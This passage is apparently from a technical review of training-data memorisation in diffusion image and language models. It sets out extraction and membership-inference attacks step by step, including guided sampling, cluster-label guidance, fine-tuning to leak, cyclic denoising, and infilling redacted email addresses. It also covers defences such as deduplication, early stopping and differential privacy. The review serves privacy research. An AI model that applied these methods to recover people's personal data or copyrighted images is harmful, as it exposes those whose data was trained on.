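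The 2.5% figure depends considerably on pooling the 16 models, because an image counts if any of them reproduces it. It is therefore not the share that a single model leaks. In a separate test on two diffusion models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues extracted 301 and 232 images, about 0.6% and 0.5% of the dataset, from a million samples per model. Mei and colleagues found 55 images in 131,072 samples from one model, using a calibrated distance below 0.9 and a check by eye.

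The paper's abstract reports "over a thousand" extracted images, ranging from photographs of people to company logos. Of the 1,413 images extracted in the main experiments, 1,280 came from the small CIFAR-10 models, whose training pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and 133 came from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. The Stable Diffusion and Imagen images are better evidence that large commercial models can reproduce recognisable photographs, but the CIFAR-10 images are more useful for studying memorisation under controlled conditions.

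### Diffusion models and GANs

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns noise into a picture in one pass, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. The generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's feedback. A diffusion model's denoiser trains directly on noisy versions of the images, so one might expect it to retain more of them than a GAN would.

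Nasr and colleagues tested this on five GANs and two diffusion models that others had trained on CIFAR-10, generating a million samples from each. Lower FID means better pictures.

| Model | Type | Images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM (Ho and colleagues) | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
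| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

The claim that diffusion models memorise twice as much as comparable GANs rests mainly on one pair with the same FID, OpenAI-DDPM and StyleGAN-ADA. Both diffusion models tested leaked more training images than every GAN, so it is fairly clear that diffusion models memorise more, but the factor of two may not hold for other pairs. The researchers also report that better generators tend to memorise more. This pattern is uneven among the GANs, since DiffBigGAN makes much better pictures than E2GAN but leaked fewer training images.

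Their evidence from membership inference is less clear. The paper states that attacks identified 50% of the training images of diffusion models at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and less than 30% for GANs. But a chart in the preprint shows 41.8% for one GAN, BigGAN. The attack on GANs also used the discriminator, which a developer doesn't need to release with the generator.

The two types of model memorised many of the same images. The researchers extracted 361 images from a StyleGAN they had trained themselves, and 244 of these were also among the 1,280 extracted from the diffusion models. If each type had memorised images at random, they would have shared about ten. Some images seem to be easier to memorise whatever the type of model. The calibrated distance, which the researchers used for both types, may also contribute to the overlap. It more readily counts a copy of an isolated image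 than an equally close copy of an image with many similar neighbours.

### Steering generation towards the training data

All these experiments generated a large number of pictures and then searched them for copies. Mei and colleagues instead use membership inference during generation. At some of the denoising steps, their method, MGE, estimates the finished picture and computes how likely it is to be a training image, based on the denoiser's own error. It then changes the predicted noise from ε̂ to

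ε̂ − s·√(1−a)·g

where g is the direction in which a change to the noisy picture would most increase the estimated probability of membership, and s sets the strength of the push. Computing g normally requires the model's weights.

Steering can easily fool the membership test by producing a picture that scores as a training image without resembling one, much as an adversarial perturbation fools a classifier. A real copy should still score well after being altered, so MGE averages the signal over four randomly altered versions of the estimated picture, made by changing its colours, resizing it, shifting it and blanking out a patch. On CIFAR-10, the method extracted 18 images without the alterations and 141 with all four.

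In 131,072 samples, MGE extracted 141 images, compared with 55 for ordinary sampling with fresh noise and 26 for a faster sampler without fresh noise. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the same 500 captions, the three methods extracted 27, 7 and 5 images respectively. These results suggest that the ordinary attack misses many memorised images. However, Mei and colleagues tested on a 2022 model, so the numbers can't be applied to current image generators.

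The advantage on CIFAR-10 also depends on precise settings. The method found 141 images at a strength of 70, but only 70 at a strength of 60 and 58 at 80. Doubling or halving the number of pictures it finishes from each half-denoised one also cut the total to between 60 and 65. These totals are close to the 55 from ordinary sampling, although MGE needed only about a quarter of the time to reach 58. Steering does have an effect, because switching it off with everything else unchanged left only 6 images. Three repeated runs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, gave totals between 346 and 358, so the method can be stable once tuned. But the researchers could compare settings by checking the output against the training data, which a real attacker usually doesn't have.

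## Extraction without captions, from latent codes and from text models

The attack on Stable Diffusion by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues required captions from the training data, a way to identify images with many duplicates, and enough computing power to generate 175 million pictures. Later attacks work without some or all of these, but most require the model's weights or control over its sampling.

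### Cheaper searches and copied templates

The one-step attack described in the previous section removed most of the computation. But Webster still started from the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images, so he depended on the public training data as much as Carlini's team had.

He also had to recognise copies of a template, such as a shop's photograph in which only the carpet changes. For each output, Webster looked up the most similar images in the English-language part of LAION-5B and computed

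‖m ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

where x is a training image, x̂ is the output, and ⊙ multiplies two grids value by value. The mask m is 0 where the shop's pictures vary and 1 everywhere else. In the earlier example of an output that differs from a training image in only one of 16 tiles, the mask hides that tile and the distance falls to 0.

Software that removes duplicates by comparing whole pictures can leave such templates in the training data, which may explain why Stable Diffusion v2 still produced far more template copies than exact ones. Webster's totals are probably too low because his test missed some obvious copies that were cropped slightly differently.

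### Labels made from the model's own pictures

Some diffusion models take no prompt at all, so an attacker has no caption to try. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, replaced captions with labels made from the target model's own output. They had published an early version of the idea in *Extracting Training Data from Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2024). The attack has four steps:

1. Generate a large number of pictures with the target model.
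2. Summarise each picture as a list of numbers, using a network such as SSCD, and sort the pictures into about 100 clusters. Discard clusters whose members are not very similar.
3. Train a classifier to recognise which cluster a noisy picture belongs to. For a large model such as Stable Diffusion, fine-tune low-rank adapters on the cluster labels instead.
4. Generate new pictures, steering each one towards a randomly chosen cluster.

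With a classifier, the steering changes the predicted noise from ε̂ to

ε̂ − λ·√(1−a)·∇ log p(c | x')

where p(c | x') is the classifier's probability that the noisy picture x' belongs to cluster c, and λ sets the strength. This is the formula used in MGE, the membership-guided attack, with a cluster in place of membership. The idea is that a model returns to its memorised pictures often, so they form dense clusters that are worth searching.

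The table shows the share of generated images with an SSCD similarity score above 0.5 to a training image. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the researchers used three versions of it.

| Training data | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 0.64% | 1.40% | 2.37% |
| CelebA-25000 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 1.87% |
| CelebA, full | 0% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
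| ImageNet | 0% | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| LAION-5B (Stable Diffusion v1.5) | 0% | 0.34% | 0.94% |

SIDE did best on every dataset, but some of these percentages stand for very few pictures. The researchers generated only 2,560 pictures for ImageNet, so SIDE's 0.27% is seven pictures and the ordinary classifier's 0.08% is two. They also trained the face models for 1,000 to 3,000 passes over the data, which makes memorisation much more likely. For Stable Diffusion, they compared the output only with images that other researchers had already found to be memorised, so the test can show that SIDE reproduces those images more often but can't reveal new ones.

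Chen and colleagues also give a proof that labels increase memorisation. They measure memorisation by

M = KL(q‖p)

where q is a distribution concentrated tightly around the training images and p is the model's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly p matches q, so a lower M counts as more memorisation. According to the proof, M for the images with a given label is lower in a model of those images alone than in a model of the whole collection.

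The same would be true even if the models had memorised nothing. If 1% of the training images show dogs, a perfect model of the dog images makes every dog picture 100 times as likely as a perfect model of the whole collection does, because it generates only dogs. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the attack than the proof is.

MGE also works without captions, and it needs no separate classifier because it uses the target model's own error. Mei and colleagues found that they could extract more images with a better membership test. On CIFAR-10, they extracted 33, 70 and 141 different images using tests with AUCs of 0.847, 0.881 and 0.919, respectively.

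MGE normally guides generation with a single-step estimate of the finished picture. When Mei and colleagues used several denoising steps to make the estimate more accurate, the number of copies rose from 1,094 to more than 13,800, but the number of different training images copied fell from 141 to between 15 and 18.

### Fine-tuning before extraction

An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further before extracting anything. In Shake-to-Leak (2024), the attacker chooses a prompt that describes the private images they want and fine-tunes the model on pictures it generated from that prompt. These synthetic pictures form the *Shake-to-Leak (S2L) dataset*.

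In the worst case, the average number of private images extracted for each target group rose from almost none to 15.8, and the AUC of membership inference rose by 5.4 percentage points. The attack worked with several common fine-tuning methods, including low-rank adapters. The model itself generated the fine-tuning pictures, so the extra extracted images must have come from information already in its weights, which ordinary generation had rarely revealed.

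Fine-tuned models can also leak the pictures used for fine-tuning. Many people train a model on a few images of a person or a style and share the result on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, compare the shared model with the public model it came from. They assume that fine-tuning mixes the two sources like this:

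p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

where p is the original model's distribution, p′ is the fine-tuned model's, q is that of the fine-tuning images, and λ is the degree of change. Taking logarithms and solving for q gives a noise prediction aimed at the fine-tuning images:

ε_q = ε′ + ((1−λ)/λ)·(ε′ − ε)

If λ is 0.25 and the original model predicts 0.50 for a value that the fine-tuned model predicts as 0.52, the attack uses 0.52 + 3·(0.52 − 0.50) = 0.58, which exaggerates what fine-tuning changed. Wu and colleagues recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases. This is a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion's original training data, probably because each image has far more influence in a small set.

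### Cyclic denoising

Sharma and Martiniani, in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe an attack that needs no captions, extra training or access to the training data. They took the idea from the physics of disordered solids. If a machine repeatedly deforms such a solid by a small amount, the solid can settle into an arrangement that further cycles no longer change. The attack treats a picture in a similar way:

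1. Start from any picture, or from pure noise.
2. Add noise up to a chosen level, without erasing the picture completely.
3. Denoise the result all the way to a clean picture, with no prompt.
4. Use that picture as the start of the next cycle, and repeat for 10,000 cycles.
5. After every cycle, measure how similar the picture is to the previous one.

For Stable Diffusion, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two compressed codes:

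cos(zₙ, zₙ₋₁) = (zₙ · zₙ₋₁) / (‖zₙ‖·‖zₙ₋₁‖)

A value near 1 means the model rebuilt almost the same picture after the noise damaged it. If the value stays near 1 for hundreds or thousands of cycles, the researchers decode the picture and inspect it as a possible training image.

Repeated cycles can make a model produce a rare picture often. Suppose each cycle has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on a stored picture and, once there, a one in 2,000 chance of leaving it. Independent samples would show the picture about 0.1% of the time, but a long cyclic run would show it about two thirds of the time, since 0.001/(0.001 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.67.

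The noise level, which is the fraction of the denoising steps that each cycle repeats, determines what appears. At levels from 0.1 to 0.4, Stable Diffusion v1.4 settled into plain colours, simple shapes or moving stripes. Moderate levels produced logos and the placeholder images that websites show when a photograph is missing. Higher levels produced product photographs and furnished rooms. Near 1, each cycle erased almost everything, so the results were close to independent samples.

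In one run at a level of 0.86, the model settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. It then moved to a room with a white couch, left it and returned. Online shops use both rooms as backgrounds for art prints. Somepalli and colleagues had separately found the same two scenes among the most frequently copied pictures in Stable Diffusion's output and traced them to duplicated training images.

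Sharma and Martiniani's other listed images include brand logos, backpacks, a golf bag and a tote bag. Several appeared again from different starting pictures and at nearby noise levels, so they were not accidents of one run. The list is a selection, and the researchers did not estimate what share of memorised images the attack can find.

The method also worked on a small model that denoises CIFAR-10 pictures directly, without compressing them, so the stable pictures can't come only from the image encoder or decoder. One run settled on a car that Carlini's team had identified as memorised, then on its mirror image. However, the CIFAR-10 runs began from training images. The Stable Diffusion runs that started from pure noise are a better test of what an attacker could do without training data.

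#### Removing the prompt

Sharma and Martiniani then tested whether a picture stays stable because the model memorised it or only because a prompt keeps leading back to it. They ran the cycles with a prompt until the picture settled, then removed the prompt and ran another 1,000 cycles. They repeated this from five random starts for each prompt.

| Subject of the prompt | Known to be memorised | Runs still on the same picture |
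|---|---|---|
| A public figure | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| A musician's record deal | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| A singer's lawsuit | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| A streaming service | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| A footballer's new club | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| A famous album cover | No | 0 of 5 |

The album cover came out as a recognisable but changing scene rather than a copy, and it disappeared within a few cycles once the prompt was removed. The memorised pictures lasted longer, but two of the five disappeared in every run. A picture's persistence is therefore evidence that it was memorised, but its disappearance is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Only one prompt in the comparison was not linked to a memorised picture, which is too few to estimate how often the test would give a false alarm.

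#### Cost and limits

The experiments took less than 1,000 hours in total on a single graphics processor. At a noise level of 0.86, each cycle repeats 43 of the 50 denoising steps, so ten runs of 10,000 cycles use the denoiser 4.3 million times. This is far fewer than the 2.8 billion uses estimated for generating 175 million pictures, but about twice the 2 million that Webster needed. The method's main advantage over Webster's is that the attacker doesn't need captions.

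The attacker does need to control how much noise the model adds and removes. A service that returns only finished pictures doesn't allow this.

For most of the Stable Diffusion images, the evidence of copying comes from reverse image search. A close match shows that a nearly identical picture exists on the web, but not that it was in the training data. Still, coincidence is unlikely when the match is a logo or an exact product photograph.

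Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022, and SIDE and MGE were demonstrated on version 1.5 and smaller research models, so none of these results measures how much current image or video generators have memorised.

### Memorisation and the decoder

Cyclic denoising finds images that a model keeps returning to. Other researchers have studied whether the structure of the latent space helps predict which training images a latent diffusion model memorizes. Membership inference has usually worked less well on latent diffusion models than on models that denoise pixels. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, argue that earlier attacks ignored the decoder.

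They use "inversion" to mean recovering training data, rather than finding the noise that produces a given image. Their experiments measure membership inference and do not extract any images.

A decoder does not treat all codes alike. The same small change to a code may alter one picture a lot and another hardly at all. If J is the matrix that converts small changes in the code into changes in the pixels, the local distortion is

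√det(JᵀJ)

The distortion measures how much the decoder expands a small region around the code. Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the decoder multiplies changes in one by 3 and changes in the other by 0.5. The distortion is then 3·0.5 = 1.5. A real code has too many numbers for an exact calculation, so the researchers estimated the distortion from the 20 directions that the decoder stretches most.

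The pictures were divided into four equal groups by distortion, and the same membership inference attack was run within each group. Apart from some early timesteps on ImageNet, it worked better on groups with higher distortion. The difference was large for CIFAR-10 and small for CelebA, where all the pictures had similar distortion.

The researchers then measured how strongly each number within a code affects the decoded picture, and ignored the weakest 40% when computing the attack's score. The table shows the share of training images found at a 1% false positive rate by SimA, an attack that measures the size of the denoiser's output for a picture with no added noise.

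| Training data | All numbers | Weakest 40% ignored |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon, fine-tuning | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| MS-COCO, fine-tuning | 29.8% | 49.4% |
| Flickr, fine-tuning | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Ignoring a random 40% did not produce similar gains, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share found to 15.9%. Three other attacks also improved on every dataset when they used only the more influential numbers. These results are good evidence that membership information is unevenly spread through the code, but weaker evidence about large models, because the highest scores come from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for many steps on small collections.

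Developers freeze the decoder and train the denoiser only on latent codes, so the decoder can't directly cause the denoiser to memorise anything. Rao and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to how the encoder and decoder arrange the images. The amount of fine detail may also contribute. Its correlation with distortion was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet, but −0.29 on CelebA, so detail can't be the whole explanation.

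These results support a limited version of the claim that latent space reveals training data. An attacker can use the compressed code to help test whether a picture they already have was in the training data, but not to locate a training picture they have never seen.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model works with words instead of pixel values, and masking replaces noise. During training, the program hides a random fraction t of the tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts them from the rest:

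L = −E[(1/t)·Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

The sum covers the hidden tokens xᵢ. To generate text, the model starts with masks and fills in some of them at each step, in any order. Most other language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and predict each token from those before it.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one 1.1-billion-parameter model of each type on the same data. They then trained both further, for one pass over emails from Enron, an energy company whose messages became public. To test for memorisation, they prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and had it generate the continuation.

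An address counted as extractable if a model had at least an even chance of producing it exactly in 10,000 attempts, which requires only about a 1 in 14,400 chance per attempt. By this generous standard, the autoregressive model leaked addresses for 213 of the 3,000 prompts and the diffusion model for 16. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 0.

The diffusion model leaked its 16 addresses when it filled in one token at a time, but none when it filled in all the tokens at once. Suppose the training data make two names equally likely, Anna Berg and John Hill. A model that chooses both words at once may produce Anna Hill, and it produces Anna Berg only a quarter of the time. If it chooses Anna first, it can use that word to choose Berg, which raises the chance to one half.

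Luo and colleagues prove that smaller steps never reduce the chance of an exact copy, provided that the order stays fixed and that additional correct words never make the remaining ones harder to predict. In their experiments, the chance generally rose with the number of steps.

But the number of steps can't explain the gap between 213 and 16, because both models filled in one token at a time. The researchers suggest that random masking makes it harder for a model to learn long, unbroken passages. An autoregressive model also trains on exactly the task in this test, continuing a text from its beginning.

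A larger diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, leaked 179 addresses, close to the autoregressive model's 213. But it has about seven times as many parameters and was trained on roughly 150 times as much text, so the matched pair is the better comparison of the two methods.

### Filling in blanks from both sides

Giving a model only the beginning of a text ignores the main ability of a diffusion language model, which is to use the words on both sides of a gap. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, therefore let the attacker choose which tokens to reveal. If m marks the hidden positions and g is the model's procedure for filling them, a text x counts as extracted when

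g(x with m hidden) = x

The attacker already has part of the text, so this is reconstruction rather than extraction in the strict sense. The same is true of tests that give the attacker only the beginning of the text.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 text sequences and tested it on 100-token passages with half the tokens hidden. The model restored 0.18% of the passages exactly when they revealed the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when they revealed 25 tokens at each end. When they revealed 50 random tokens, it filled in 56% of the missing tokens correctly but restored only 0.37% of the passages exactly. Many of the correct tokens were probably easy to guess from their neighbours, so the 56% is poor evidence of memorisation.

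Their most serious test uses redacted documents. Suppose a company trains a model on its emails, and a court later makes it release copies of them with the addresses blacked out. An attacker can put masks where the addresses were and ask the model to fill them in. The table shows the share of email addresses each model recovered exactly after training for five passes on 10,000 Enron messages.

| Model | Text before the address | Candidates ranked with the text after it | Infilling |
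|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (autoregressive) | 35.9% | 49.9% | Not tested |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 16.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

In the middle method, the attacker generates 16 possible addresses from the text before the gap, adds the text after the gap to each, and keeps the version with the highest probability under the model. This lets an autoregressive model make some use of the later text.

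Infilling recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many email addresses and phone numbers as using the earlier text alone. Most of this came from fine-tuning on the emails rather than from clues in the surrounding text. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered only 1.4% of the addresses by infilling.

The two studies are compatible because they give the attacker different information. Luo and colleagues compared the models using only earlier text, and Wang and Asokan confirmed that diffusion models leak less under that condition. They also found that this condition greatly understates what a diffusion model can reveal to someone who also has the later text. LLaMA2 with ranked candidates still recovered more email addresses than either diffusion model did with the later text. The three models had been trained differently before the experiment, so the size of that lead can't be attributed to the generation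 method alone.

Infilling also lets an attacker work backwards from a response to its prompt. After fine-tuning on prompt-response pairs, LLaDA recovered the exact prompt from the response 3.4% of the time, and Dream 1.8%. A published response could therefore expose a private prompt if the developer had trained the model on both.

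## Why some examples are memorised, and what reduces it

A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly would memorise everything. The objective covers only the images in the dataset, and the best possible denoiser for those images estimates the clean picture as a weighted average of them:

x̂ = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x' − √a·xᵢ‖² / (2(1−a)))

The perfect denoiser gives the most weight to the training images that, once scaled by √a, are closest to the noisy picture x'. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the single closest image, and generation ends on a copy of it. Real models mostly generate new pictures, so they must fall well short of the perfect denoiser. Memorisation comes from whatever brings a model closer to it, either for the whole dataset or for particular images.

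### Length of training

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 pixels wide. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models needed about 100,000 training steps to make good pictures, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, so they appeared later in training when the dataset was larger.

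| Training images | Good pictures from step | Copies from about step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 |

These rows follow from the two rules. A developer who stops training at step 200,000 gets good, original pictures with 1,000 or 10,000 training images. With 200 images, copying starts before the pictures are good, so there is no safe time to stop. With about 333 images, copying starts just as the pictures become good.

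Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later in larger datasets, in proportion to their size, even when the model trains on the whole dataset at every step. In that setup, the model has seen each image equally often after a given number of steps, so differences in repetition cannot explain the delay. They could have explained it in most of the runs, which used batches of 512 images. Copying in those runs began after 300 steps for each image in the dataset, by which point the model had seen every image about 150,000 times, whatever the dataset's size.

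Their own explanation is that the perfect denoiser has a smooth part, which any large sample of faces would share, and a jagged part, which depends on the exact images. Neural networks learn smooth functions first. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, worked out the timing for a simplified network. It learns a pattern of strength λ after a time of roughly

τ ≈ n·m/(d·λ)

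where n is the number of images, m the number of noisy versions of each and d the number of pixel values. Patterns shared by the whole dataset have a strength of about n·m/d, so n cancels and the time stays constant. Patterns tied to the noise around single images have a strength of about m, which gives a time of n/d.

The theory assumes a very wide network whose weights barely change during training, but one experiment supports it in an ordinary network. Urfin and colleagues trained a U-Net on 256 faces with a penalty that damped the weaker patterns. The network produced no copies of the training faces during 10,000 steps of training, whereas without the penalty about half its pictures were copies. The penalty did not raise the error on unseen faces.

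A separate group, led by Favero, also found that the training time before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The overview *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes this as a convincing explanation of why practical models don't copy more. I would not apply the figure of 300 steps to those models, though.

Most developers use a different training algorithm, Adam, which reaches both stages in far fewer steps. The result also describes a dataset of distinct images as a whole, and can't explain why Stable Diffusion copied a few particular images out of 160 million.

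### Model size and quality

Nasr and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with 25 million to 130 million weights, all to a similar image quality. At a false positive rate of 5%, membership inference identified 17.3% of the smallest model's training images and 42.6% of the largest model's. The rise was uneven, since one model with 58 million weights leaked about as much as some larger ones.

A possible reason, based on the timing results, is that a larger model gets further into memorisation in the same number of steps. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of their network, it reached both stages in about half the steps. However, they tried only networks with 1 million to 16 million weights, far fewer than a commercial model has.

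The evidence that better models leak more doesn't separate model quality from training time. Nasr and colleagues tested one model at successive points in its training. As FID improved, the share of training images they could identify at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%, but the better versions had also trained for longer. In the experiments on faces, FID stopped improving long before copying began, which suggests that training time is the cause.

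### Duplicates

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in its training data, though 100 copies still make up less than one in a million of the training images. Each copy adds its own weight to the weighted average above, so 100 copies pull the denoiser towards the picture 100 times as strongly as one does.

The extraction attack looked only at duplicated images, so removing duplicates and training again gives better evidence of duplication's effect. Retraining without duplicates reduced copying but left most of it in place. Duplication therefore makes memorisation more likely, but a model can also memorise images that appear only once, as Imagen did with three.

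### Unusual or typical examples

Those three images came from the 500 most unusual in Imagen's training data, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that outliers are more exposed. However, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models are more likely to memorise typical examples than outliers.

The researchers worked mainly with artificial strings and could calculate exactly how typical each one was. A set of rules splits a starting symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on until there are 16. Every symbol has four possible splits, and at one level some splits are more common than others. The rules allow 6.44 billion strings. The researchers trained diffusion models on 20,000 different ones and recorded when each first appeared in the models' output. On average, strings built from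 common parts appeared earlier.

The same happened with 10,000 photographs of celebrities, where the researchers estimated how typical each photograph was from 40 labels such as "bald". To identify copies, they used the same test as Bonnaire and colleagues, which compares a generated image's distance to the nearest training image with its distance to the second nearest. This test should detect copies of unusual photographs more easily, because a typical photograph has close neighbours that make its copies harder to recognise. Typical photographs still came first, which makes the finding more convincing.

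Differences in definition and setting could explain much of the conflict:

- **What counts as unusual.** Nasr and colleagues measured an image's distance from its neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured how common its parts are. A picture can combine common parts in a way that leaves it with few neighbours.
- **What counts as exposed.** The newer study recorded when a model first generates an example. Membership inference measures the denoiser's error, which may fall on an unusual image long before the model ever generates it.
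- **Captions.** Imagen received the caption of each unusual image, which may have singled that image out. The models in the newer study had no prompts.

The earlier evidence is also weak. The Imagen test covered only outliers, with no matching set of ordinary images that appeared once. Nasr and colleagues did compare the two groups on CIFAR-10, where membership inference succeeded for 95.6% of outliers and 94.1% of typical images, a statistically significant but very small difference.

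For small models without prompts, the stronger case is therefore that typical examples come out first. However, common strings came out no earlier than others when the uneven probabilities applied to the first split, which corresponds to an image's class. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same large text-to-image model, so the question remains open for such models.

### Text conditioning

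Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to the padding of short prompts in its text encoder, CLIP. The encoder always produces 77 vectors, so the software fills any unused positions by repeating the token that marks the end of the text. CLIP's training optimises only the vector at the end marker to represent the whole sentence, so the padding gives the denoiser dozens of near-copies of that summary.

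The researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image, changed some of the vectors, and compared each new image with the original output. Images that score above 0.5 on the SSCD scale are usually considered copies.

| Change to the text vectors | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| End marker set to zero | 0.95 |
| Words and end marker replaced by average padding | 0.50 |
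| Words set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| Padding and end marker set to zero | 0.04 |

The words of the prompt still matter, because the encoder uses them to compute the padding. But the padding is evidently the main trigger for the denoiser to reproduce the memorised picture.

Kim and No argue that the repeated end marker, more than duplicated images, explains why some versions of Stable Diffusion memorise more than others. Version 2.1 pads prompts with a neutral token and makes almost no exact copies. However, its developers also changed the text encoder and removed duplicates, so comparing the versions can't isolate the effect of padding. That would take two training runs that differ only in how they pad the prompts.

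### Removing duplicates

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing near-duplicate images from the data before training. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 such images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 and repeated their extraction test, the number of training images they recovered fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986.

They expect deduplication to help more with models like Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on duplication. Deduplication requires only a search for near-duplicates and, in this test, the loss of about a tenth of the data. Many developers remove only images with identical URLs and captions, which misses resized or recompressed copies.

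Deduplication doesn't protect unique images from extraction, and it can miss templates if the software compares whole images. It also offers no specific protection against membership inference. A more varied dataset may help where deduplication doesn't, since Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models took longer to memorise datasets with more rare features.

### Stopping early

The two timescales suggest stopping training after the model first produces good images but before it starts copying training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also concludes that early stopping can prevent memorisation, and demonstrates this on a model trained on 16,384 images. Stopping early also saves computing time and, in the small experiments, did not reduce image quality.

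It is hard to know when to stop training. FID is a poor guide because it can stay flat while copying increases. Nasr and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 models early, at the best FID, but the models still leaked heavily. The denoiser's error on held-out images is a better signal because it starts to rise before whole copies appear.

Even then, a model may already be reusing parts of its training examples. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimate this by

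λ = (N_c − N_g·f) / (N_g·(1 − f))

where N_g is the number of valid parts the model generated, N_c is how many of them occur in the training data, and f is the share of all valid parts that the training data contain. Suppose f is 20% and 360 of 1,000 generated parts occur in the training data. Chance accounts for 200, so λ = 160/800 = 0.2, meaning that the model copies about a fifth of the time. In their experiments, λ rose before the models produced any complete copies.

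Membership inference can work after even less training, because it exploits a gap in error between training examples and unseen ones that appears before the model starts copying. Early stopping therefore protects better against extraction than against membership inference.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

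P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition directly limits membership inference:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of the training images. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula allows an attack to find all of them. Training at ε = 10 may still reduce leaks in practice, but the guarantee alone puts almost no limit on this attack.

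The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. It computes a gradient gᵢ for every image in a batch of B, shrinks any that is longer than a limit C, and adds random noise:

g = (1/B)·(Σ gᵢ·min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ·C·z)

Here z is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, so an unusual image can't change the weights much more than any other image.

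When Nasr and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with differentially private SGD, training failed to converge even at ε = 50 or more, a setting with almost no formal privacy protection. Either clipping the gradients or adding noise alone also made training fail.

Others have since made private training work on small images. A comparison in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) lists an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, from a 2023 model first trained on public images. The ordinary models that Nasr and colleagues tested scored about 3. Stronger privacy still greatly reduces image quality. The paper's own method, which switches to a public denoiser after a short private stage, reached an FID of 30.4 at ε = 0.3 or below.

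How much private training harms a model's usefulness depends on what its images are for. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) compares private training at ε = 10 with the same method without noise on four datasets. FID more than doubled on all of them, rising from 6.6 to 20.3 on one, but classification accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. In *DP-DocLDM* (2025), which generates scanned documents, two classifiers did better on one small collection with private synthetic data than when they trained privately on the real documents. They reached 78% to 82% accuracy with the synthetic data. With private training on the real documents, one reached 44% to 46% and the other 71% to 74%.

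Private training still produces much worse results than ordinary training on realistic pictures. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) trained models from scratch on photographs of animals and on another image collection, and ordinary training gave a far better FID than any of the private methods. The paper also tested a weaker guarantee that treats a blurred version of each photograph as public and protects only the detail.

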